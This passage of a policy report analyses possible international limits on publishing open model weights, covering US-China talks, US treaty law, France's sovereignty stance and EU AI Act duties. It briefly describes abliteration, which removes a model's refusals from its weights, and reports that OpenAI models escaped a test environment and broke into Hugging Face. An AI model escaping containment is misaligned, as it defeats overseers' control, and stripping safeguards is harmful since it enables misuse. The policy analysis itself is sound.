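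The two governments announced what they had agreed after the visit:

- a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November;
- a channel through which each could tell the other about AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese and American texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term. The discrepancy is harmless in a promise to talk, but it would matter more in a release agreement, where the two governments would need the same definitions of a model, a threshold and publication.

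The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, Fortune, 2026). The incident channel lacked detail. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained how serious an incident had to be to trigger one. In mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

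Such a channel could be useful for open models even without a ban. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. If they had found something alarming, an American official could have used the channel to ask Beijing to delay the release. After publication, a warning could only help defenders prepare. But it is unclear whether a worrying test result would count as an incident, because nothing has happened yet.

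Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence but could not allow dialogue to "drift toward global governance", and that it rejected any "globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the administration had also asked the G20, the forum of the largest economies, not to govern AI.

### From September to Shenzhen

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks with China, said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This was the item on the announced agenda closest to open weights, because most proposals for release limits depend on such tests. But the administration's testing framework covers only closed models, so if Bessent's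 officials recommended that China test open models, they would be recommending something they had decided not to ask of American developers.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' meeting. Earlier that day, Trump told the other leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Accounts differ on what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he opposed any "globalist" regulation.

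The two versions of Trump's remark differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. If he said "robust", he would presumably reject a strict release limit whoever proposed it, including Xi, whereas "globalist" would mean he was objecting to rules that come from international bodies. "Globalist" seems more likely, since Kratsios had used the word in September and a reporter could easily mishear it. But in both versions Trump went on to oppose anything that would control or stifle the technology, which weighs against his accepting a release ban.

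After the meeting, Trump sounded more open to limits. He said in an interview that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The term could therefore mean anything from a ban on publishing dangerous models to a hotline.

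The one substantive result concerned military AI. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He described the promise inconsistently, at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only major operations. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He was offering competition as the answer to a problem that release limits are meant to address.

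Open weights do not seem to have been on the agenda in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, as both governments had planned, or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. The APEC leaders adopted a general declaration and the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (People's Daily, 2026), whose title suggests more interest in jobs than in security.

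Three days before the leaders met, Washington announced its new limits on Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the limits would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does opposition to global governance rule out a treaty?

One reading of this record is that the United States will not sign an international agreement limiting the release of model weights. Vance objected to regulation from any source. The administration voted against a UN panel that could only write reports, and Kratsios treats even a bilateral dialogue as something that might turn into global governance. A government that opposes an advisory panel is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors or a treaty body with a say over what American companies publish. On this reading, the dialogue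 with China is a way to manage a crisis, and officials will resist attempts to expand it.

The other reading relies on the exact wording of the refusals. Kratsios rejected control by international bodies but endorsed cooperation between sovereign states in the same speeches. A deal with China that each government enforced at home would need no UN agency and give nobody authority over the United States.

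Some good evidence supports this second reading. In December 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Less than a year later, Trump made Xi a promise about human involvement in military decisions, a closely related subject. The texts and the diplomatic situations differed, but the administration found it easier to make such a promise to one rival than to join the other 190 or so members of the UN.

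Trump has even proposed an international system of verification. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, a day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, he announced an American-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspectors. It would use an "AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. He gave few details. Still, he was willing to consider international enforcement, with a role for the UN, against biological weapons, the danger that most worries many supporters of release limits.

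The second reading therefore fits the record better, but a bilateral deal would meet only one of the two objections American officials have made. It would address their objection to who decides, but not their objection to restricting AI companies at all. Trump's promises to Xi so far concern how governments talk to each other and how armies behave. A release limit would restrict what Nvidia, Meta or a university may publish, and the administration has declined to set such limits even through its own voluntary framework.

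The United States has been willing to restrict companies when it saw an urgent danger. The June order against Anthropic was far more drastic than anything Kratsios had criticised at the UN, so the objection to restricting companies is weaker in practice than in the speeches. An agreement that covered a few demonstrated dangers and left the two governments to apply it themselves would have the best chance of acceptance. MIRI's draft would face both objections, because it includes a technical body and would place Chinese inspectors at American training runs.

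A bilateral agreement would leave out developers in other countries, who could go on publishing model weights, but those countries could join later. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference, and most of the world later joined the resulting treaty. This administration would run into difficulty when other states asked for a neutral agency to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the nuclear treaty.

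### What the president could sign without the Senate

Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. In 1999, for example, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. American law also allows several other kinds of international agreement, and other governments often care more about whether a promise is binding than about what Americans call it.

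| Form | Approval in Congress | Binding under international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved in 1997 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Yes | Interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, 1972 |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None, though the government must inform Congress | Yes | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 |
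| Political commitment | None | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The incident channel resembles the hotline, and the president can run it without Congress. A release limit is harder because it needs a domestic law, and the president cannot create a crime by signing an agreement. Even a Senate-approved treaty might need such a law, since American courts do not enforce every treaty directly.

The United States might be able to restrict the publication of model weights under existing export law, without a new statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for the export of sensitive technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations. The president could promise China that the United States would require a licence to publish weights above a threshold, and the department could then write the rule. That rule would face the same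 First Amendment challenges as a new statute.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act may also limit this route. It forbids the government to accept militarily significant limits on American armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with approval from Congress. The Act probably would not apply to a limit on models that companies publish for civilian use, but it might apply if the limit also covered the models that the Pentagon uses.

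Executive agreements are quick to make, and the next president can usually abandon them just as quickly. Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, three years after his predecessor concluded it. He could do so partly because it was only a political commitment, but presidents have also withdrawn from full treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Approval from Congress gives another country some assurance that a promise has support in both parties, but does not make it permanent.

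Withdrawal from a ban on releasing model weights would be especially damaging. Companies could publish every model they had held back within a day of a president lifting the ban, and a later president could not undo the releases. When a president abandons a limit on missiles, by contrast, the other side can see new missiles appear over several years and respond.

The Senate could also weaken the American commitment to a release ban. When it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it attached a reservation that the treaty did not permit restrictions on constitutionally protected speech. Senators would very likely demand a similar reservation to a release ban. The American obligation would then be weaker than China's, because it would depend on whether judges classified model weights as protected speech.

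The two governments could also act without a joint text. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Both countries removed thousands of weapons without ratifying anything, though outsiders could never fully verify the Soviet and later Russian cuts.

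Parallel rules of this sort would suit open weights fairly well. China's October draft already requires a company to get a licence, though an automatic one, before it publishes the weights of its largest models. The United States could adopt a similar requirement under export law, and each government could then refuse licences for models that failed an agreed set of tests. Verification would be easier than it was for warheads in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model. Trump and Xi could each present the arrangement as a national decision that no foreign body had imposed. However, the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting to license the publication of American open models.

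## Why does France support open models?

French leaders support open models mainly because they do not want the country to depend on American AI services. France is the third established producer state, largely because of Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023. If the United States and China agreed to require licences for releasing open models, French developers could still publish theirs. The French government does not appear to have taken a public position on a binding release limit.

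### Independence without American budgets

France backed open models before Mistral existed. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer and published the weights.

President Emmanuel Macron usually talks about sovereignty rather than openness. Shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, he named technological sovereignty in AI as a strategic goal, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In New Delhi a year later, he said that France and India had both chosen independence over reliance on dominant powers, and cited Mistral as the French example (Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*).

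geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) makes a fuller case for openness. Only China and the United States can hope to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished products, so other countries should build on models that anyone may use, study and modify. They can then adapt those models to their own history, culture and public services. This is a good answer for a country that cannot match American spending, but it does not solve the problem of hardware. In June 2025 Macron hailed Mistral's new cloud platform as "our fight for sovereignty, for strategic autonomy", as Computer Weekly reported, although the platform uses Nvidia's processors.

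Open releases also helped Mistral build a reputation. It published its first model in September 2023, a few months after its founding, and let companies use it for free. Macron wants French and European buyers to help such companies grow. In November 2025, he urged public authorities and industry to support European AI, saying, "We have to stop being naïve" (Science|Business).

The state is also a large customer. In June 2026 David Amiel, the minister responsible for the civil service, began extending several AI tools to all state employees. According to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), staff may not use services such as ChatGPT and get a French model instead. In September, Amiel and the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, signed a pact with the French software industry to speed up the use of sovereign tools in government (DINUM, *Pacte Numérique et IA*).

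### The fight over foundation models in 2023

In autumn 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The draft would have put stricter duties on developers of the more powerful foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against these duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their opposition to pressure from domestic AI companies, including Mistral. One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

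The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a joint paper quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Companies could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The rules would apply to both large and small providers, at first without sanctions.

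The governments argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. That principle would rule out most release limits, because rules on uses apply to whoever deploys a model and don't stop its developer from releasing the weights. Critics replied that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises.

France got part of what it wanted. The final deal, reached in December 2023, included binding duties and fines for developers of powerful models. But it exempted open models from some duties and let companies use a code of practice to show compliance. It reserved the heaviest duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk because they were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral's models at the time were well below that level. Macron was still unhappy, and said within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce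 or invent.

France accepted the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, only as a hosted service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered some members of the European Parliament, who had heard that strict rules would hurt an independent European champion of open AI. The launch showed that helping Mistral and protecting open releases were different aims, though it did not refute the case for open models.

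### The Paris summit

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France, China, India and others endorsed a declaration calling for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The declaration did not define "open" or mention model weights, so a signatory could ban the release of dangerous models without contradicting it. Its commitment to avoid market concentration was clearer, and supporters of open models often cite that goal as a reason to publish them.

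France also used the summit to launch Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that supports open tools and data. It began with $400 million from governments, charities and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Investments in French infrastructure announced at the summit totalled €109 billion, more than two hundred times Current AI's starting fund. Most of that was private money for data centres, which can run closed models just as well as open ones.

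### The American order of June 2026

The US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models on 12 June 2026, three days before Macron hosted the G7 summit in Evian. Le Hénanff told French radio that the suspension would let Europe "reduce its technological dependences" (RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026)).

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, went further in *Dependence Day?* (2026), saying that the "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis. It also called the episode a serious threat to open-source AI, because advanced models were becoming a scarce resource in the hands of a few companies. It argued that talk of existential risk served to justify locking these models down. The order applied only to closed models, so the threat the council saw to open ones was indirect. But the order is probably the best evidence France has for its sovereignty argument,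 because a ministry running Mistral's weights on its own servers would have lost nothing on 12 June.

French ministers were less outspoken than the council. At a technology conference in Paris on 17 June, Economy Minister Roland Lescure said that concern about AI was good but warned against being guided by fear. His German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, said of the American decision that "rules can change overnight" (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*).

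France still wanted access to the American models. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give it to other countries (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains the French view that denying such models to allies was dangerous in itself, because governments need them to defend their energy, water and health networks. Guaranteed access for defenders could therefore be part of a bargain in which France accepted a release limit, although after June France would want more than an American promise.

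### Chinese models in French ministries

The French Treasury gave about a hundred of its staff access to Alibaba's Qwen in early June 2026. It stopped the trial on 23 June after several users reported slanted answers on China-related subjects, and a Mistral model replaced Qwen the next day (Clubic's *IA chinoise* (2026)).

The state kept using Chinese models, however. Its digital directorate, DINUM, runs Albert API, a platform that connects public bodies' software to AI models. The platform supports more than 70 projects and handles over 100,000 requests a week, according to *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026). It offered Qwen3-Coder for programming, and a trial of DeepSeek V4 Flash began on 26 July. DINUM named the DeepSeek model as Qwen3-Coder's replacement from the end of October, and warns in its description of the model that it may censor some answers.

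The two decisions are compatible because a slanted account of Chinese policy matters more to a Treasury economist than to a programmer. Still, the flaws CrowdStrike found in code written by DeepSeek-R1 suggest that programmers should be careful too. For now, France seems willing to use Chinese weights where they are useful. An international ban on releasing weights would therefore deprive French ministries of future versions of these models as well as new open releases from Mistral.

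### What France has said about limits

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and on 29 May the group's digital ministers adopted a non-binding text on openness in Paris. The G7 (2026) text distinguishes four kinds of open AI:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** the developer releases the weights, the code and all the training data under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** the same, except that the developer may describe data it cannot legally or technically share.
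- **Open Weights AI:** the weights and the code needed to run the model, under an open-source licence.
- **Weights Available AI:** the same files, under a licence that restricts their use.

Kimi K3's licence would put it in the last group. The ministers credit open-weight models with good value for money, local adaptation and "strategic digital autonomy". They also accept that governments should consider dual-use concerns and security weaknesses. The ministers' labels should help buyers but would be of little use in a release limit, because the weights are public in all four cases.

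In September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were among the first signatories, but Macron was not.

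His absence is weak evidence that he opposed the call. It stayed open for others to endorse, and Macron's declaration in November cited it as groundwork. In March 2024, a commission that advised the French government had also proposed a world AI organisation to evaluate and regulate AI systems.

Macron's declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November, is the closest France has come to discussing a release limit. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Mistral, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic. In it, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing this risk "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". The text specifically mentions abliteration, a technique that finds the internal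 pattern behind a model's refusals and deletes it from the weights.

That wording identifies the main problem with publishing dangerous models, but commits nobody to solving it. Developers promise to be able to shut down models only where operations are "within their control", and they do not control published weights. Another passage commits the signatories to following safety standards set or recognised by national authorities throughout a model's life. An authority could use this passage to require a test before publication, but the text does not oblige it to.

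*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration has no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Of the three established producer states, only France made even these modest commitments.

### Safety, industry and Mistral's closed models

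France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, shortly before the Paris summit. It brings together existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory, and has no separate legal status and no power to block a release. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises. The directorate's job is to promote French industry, so it could face an awkward choice if the institute's testers found that Mistral's next open model was dangerous. It has not had to make that choice so far, partly because the open models that have most worried foreign testers are Chinese.

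Mistral's own releases complicate the French case. It has kept some strong models closed since Mistral Large, but in December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. If it used as much training data as Kimi K2, its main training run took

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A ban at 10^24 would then have stopped the release, while one at 10^25 would not.

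Mistral would still have a business under even the stricter ban, since it also sells hosted models and computing. The French state would not have to give up sovereignty either, because Mistral could supply weights to ministries privately. The armed forces ministry already has a framework agreement with the company. French universities, start-ups and independent developers would lose more, because they could not count on such arrangements. The government would also depend heavily on one supplier.

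A new European laboratory might eventually reduce that dependence. On 2 December 2026 France and six other states, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative, which combines public computing power with private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. If it produced a strong model, European governments could share the weights among themselves without publishing them. But the largest American technology companies spend far more than that on AI, so France will probably need other people's open models for some time.

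### Who would negotiate for France

France could not sign a release ban by itself. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. The AI Act already sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, and a ban on publishing weights would change what those developers may do.

The Commission would need a mandate from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, and would then normally negotiate for all of them. For example, in September 2024 the Commission signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on behalf of the EU, and France did not sign separately.

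France would have influence over the mandate but probably no veto. On internal market matters, blocking a Council decision usually requires at least four states that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. The 2023 coalition met the population threshold but would have needed a fourth government. Merz has since signed the call for mandatory testing, so France could not assume that Germany would help it resist a limit.

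National security is an exception, because it remains the responsibility of each member state. France could negotiate alone on the models its armed forces use, but a company that posts weights on a public website is acting in the European market. If a treaty covered both, the EU and all its members might have to sign it, and France would then have to ratify it. This would give France more leverage than a vote in the Council, particularly if China and the United States wanted French developers to be bound from the start.

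## What limits on open models has the European Union accepted?

The European Union lets developers publish the weights of powerful AI models, but they must still test those models and reduce their risks. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets these rules for any company that offers a model in the EU, even from abroad. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would achieve little once people have downloaded the weights.

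### The open-source exemption and where it ends

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

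Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of these models have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of qualifying open models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. Those outside the EU don't need to appoint a European representative either. The Commission reasons that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary of that data are still required.

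The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this category. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Recital 104, an explanatory paragraph of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an open licence is not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" if a model presents a systemic risk.

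Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers. The article does not distinguish between open and closed models.

### What counts as open

Many models that people call open would not qualify for the exemption. According to the Commission's guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a user's business reaches a certain size, so Kimi K3's licence would probably fail.

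The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough information for others to use it. The developer may not charge for the model or collect users' personal data in return, except data it needs strictly for security, but it may sell optional support or a premium version with extra tools.

A developer may release a model under an open licence and still forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, or check users' identities before they download the weights. But identity checks would do little to contain a dangerous model, because the licence must let every user pass the weights on.

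Whether a licence counts as open affects only the developer's paperwork. A company that publishes a systemic-risk model has the same safety duties under any licence.

### Before publishing a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the systemic-risk threshold, and then publish its weights under a fully open licence. The developer must estimate the training compute before the main run begins. Once it knows the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines allow a 30% error in the estimate, but an estimate 30% lower would still exceed 10^25 FLOP.

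The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This argument might well succeed in 2026, since the largest closed models use many times more compute. But the Commission would also look at benchmark scores, and an efficient developer might get close to the frontier with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Promised safeguards don't help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. All the duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the developer's case, after which only the copyright policy and the training summary would remain.

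If the argument fails, the developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following a Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, and published it in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign, but those that don't must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for systemic-risk models. Under the Code, the developer would have to do the following before release:

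- **Write a safety framework** that explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must finish this within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release.
- **Assess four kinds of risk**: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks.
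- **Test the model**, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.
- **Protect the weights from theft** until it publishes them.
- **Decide whether the risks are acceptable**, with a margin for error, and hold back the model if they are not.
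- **Send a report** to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the day of release.

The tests are much harder for an open model to pass. The Code requires safeguards that suit how the developer plans to distribute the model and that withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. Since users can remove a published model's refusals, the developer would need to show that the model is safe without them, perhaps because the training data contained no dangerous material.

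The Code also lists keeping the weights private at first as one possible safeguard. A developer following the Code in good faith would therefore not publish the weights of a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, at least until better protections exist. In that sense, the EU has already accepted a limit on releases.

But the developer applies this limit to itself. Neither the Act nor the Code requires official approval before release, and the AI Office may not receive the full report until the day the weights go online. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 working days later. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel complained in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that release decisions rested solely on developers' judgment, with no shared standards. The Code supplies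 part of a standard but leaves the decision to the developer.

Early notification partly makes up for this, because the Commission may learn about a model months before anyone can download it. The guidelines also encourage developers to cooperate informally during training. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If officials used that time well, they could raise objections while the developer still had the only copy.

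### After copies circulate

Some duties become easier once the weights are public. Most independent researchers who need access to the model can download it, and the developer no longer has to guard the weights. The developer can still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model remains among its best, send the AI Office a new report every six months. Duties that depend on controlling or observing the model become much harder to meet.

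| Duty or demand | Hosted closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for dangerous use | The developer can monitor requests | It must search forums, code repositories and research papers, or wait for people to contact it |
| Report serious incidents | Its records may show what the model did | It may hear about an incident only from the police, the press or a victim |
| Fix a newly discovered danger | It can update the model for every user | It can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one |
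| Withdraw or recall the model | It can switch the service off | It can take down its own page, but not other people's copies |

The Code gives developers between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm. They have two days if their model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. This period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. An open developer could therefore comply without reporting most attacks to the Commission, because attackers run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

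The Act also does little about people who modify a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case the line would be

(2 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of Kimi K2.5. Stripping out a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who does it and posts the result would normally have none of these duties, although other laws might apply. The original developer must anticipate such versions in its tests.

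The European Commission's recall power under *Article 93* has the same weakness. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. These measures apply to the provider, here the company that trained the model. Someone else who hosts a copy is not usually a provider, and someone who keeps a copy on a private computer certainly isn't.

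A late withdrawal might still help by making the model harder for casual users to find, and cautious companies would probably stop using it. But it would do the least to stop criminals, who have strong reasons to keep their copies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Most of the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order changes. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Mistral Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply.

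Shortly before the powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through a package called the digital omnibus. The package postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit content without the subject's consent (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The consolidated text from July 2026 leaves the open-source exemption and the recall power unchanged.

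Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. It is unclear whether any of those questions concerned an open model.

The most public dispute so far involved closed models. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

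*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Doubt about what officials may do before release matters more for open models, because their weights cannot be kept private afterwards.

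The Commission also has few people to enforce the rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Its AI safety unit had about 40 by late September. The experts who led the drafting of the Code said the safety unit needed 100, in a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the Code. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

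The EU's rules could be hardest to apply to Chinese open models. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository where Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market, and the developer is responsible rather than the repository. The Commission could therefore investigate Z.ai over GLM-5.3, which can build complete software exploits by itself. Even if the model turned out to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could try to designate it as posing a systemic risk.

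Collecting a fine from a company with little business in Europe would be harder. A foreign developer can also avoid some of its duties by clearly excluding the EU from a model's licence. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider. This gives European businesses a reason to avoid the model, but hackers in Europe can still download it.

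### Could Europe's rules become an international limit?

Supporters of a release limit can point out that all 27 member governments endorsed the Act in February 2024, including France, which had opposed binding duties for powerful models a few months earlier. Some of these governments want strong open models of their own, yet they accepted a law under which a dangerous model is not exempt just because it is open. The law is better evidence of what governments will accept than a summit declaration, because companies can now face large fines under it.

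Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the developers that have also accepted the Code, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. The Code's lead drafters called the safety chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggested that it may show which practices will shape what the world expects of frontier developers.

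European officials have also had to answer practical questions that anyone drafting an international release rule would face. For example, they have decided that a public upload counts as supplying a model, and they have set how large a modification must be before whoever makes it becomes responsible for the modified model. When counting compute, a developer that merges several models must add up the compute that went into all of them. If it generates private training data with another model, it must also count the compute used to produce that data, including data it later discards.

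The rules handle distillation less well. A developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher model, so it can keep a released model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold by using more of the compute to train a teacher it never releases. Officials can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, but this only helps if they notice the model in time.

One reason not to treat the Act as a ready-made international limit is that it imposes testing duties rather than a ban. A company can publish a model trained with 10^27 FLOP if it can show that the risks are acceptable. A prohibition at 10^25 FLOP would be much stricter, and there is little reason to think that EU governments would agree to one. Even the Code's lead drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold. They had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that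 hundreds of models might soon exceed 10^25 FLOP.

The Act also regulates products on a market, so it applies when someone supplies a model as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A university that published weights purely for research might fall outside it. The Act does not cover military uses either. These limits are sensible in a law meant to regulate companies while protecting research and national defence, but they would be serious loopholes in a release ban, because a criminal can use a university's weights as easily as a company's.

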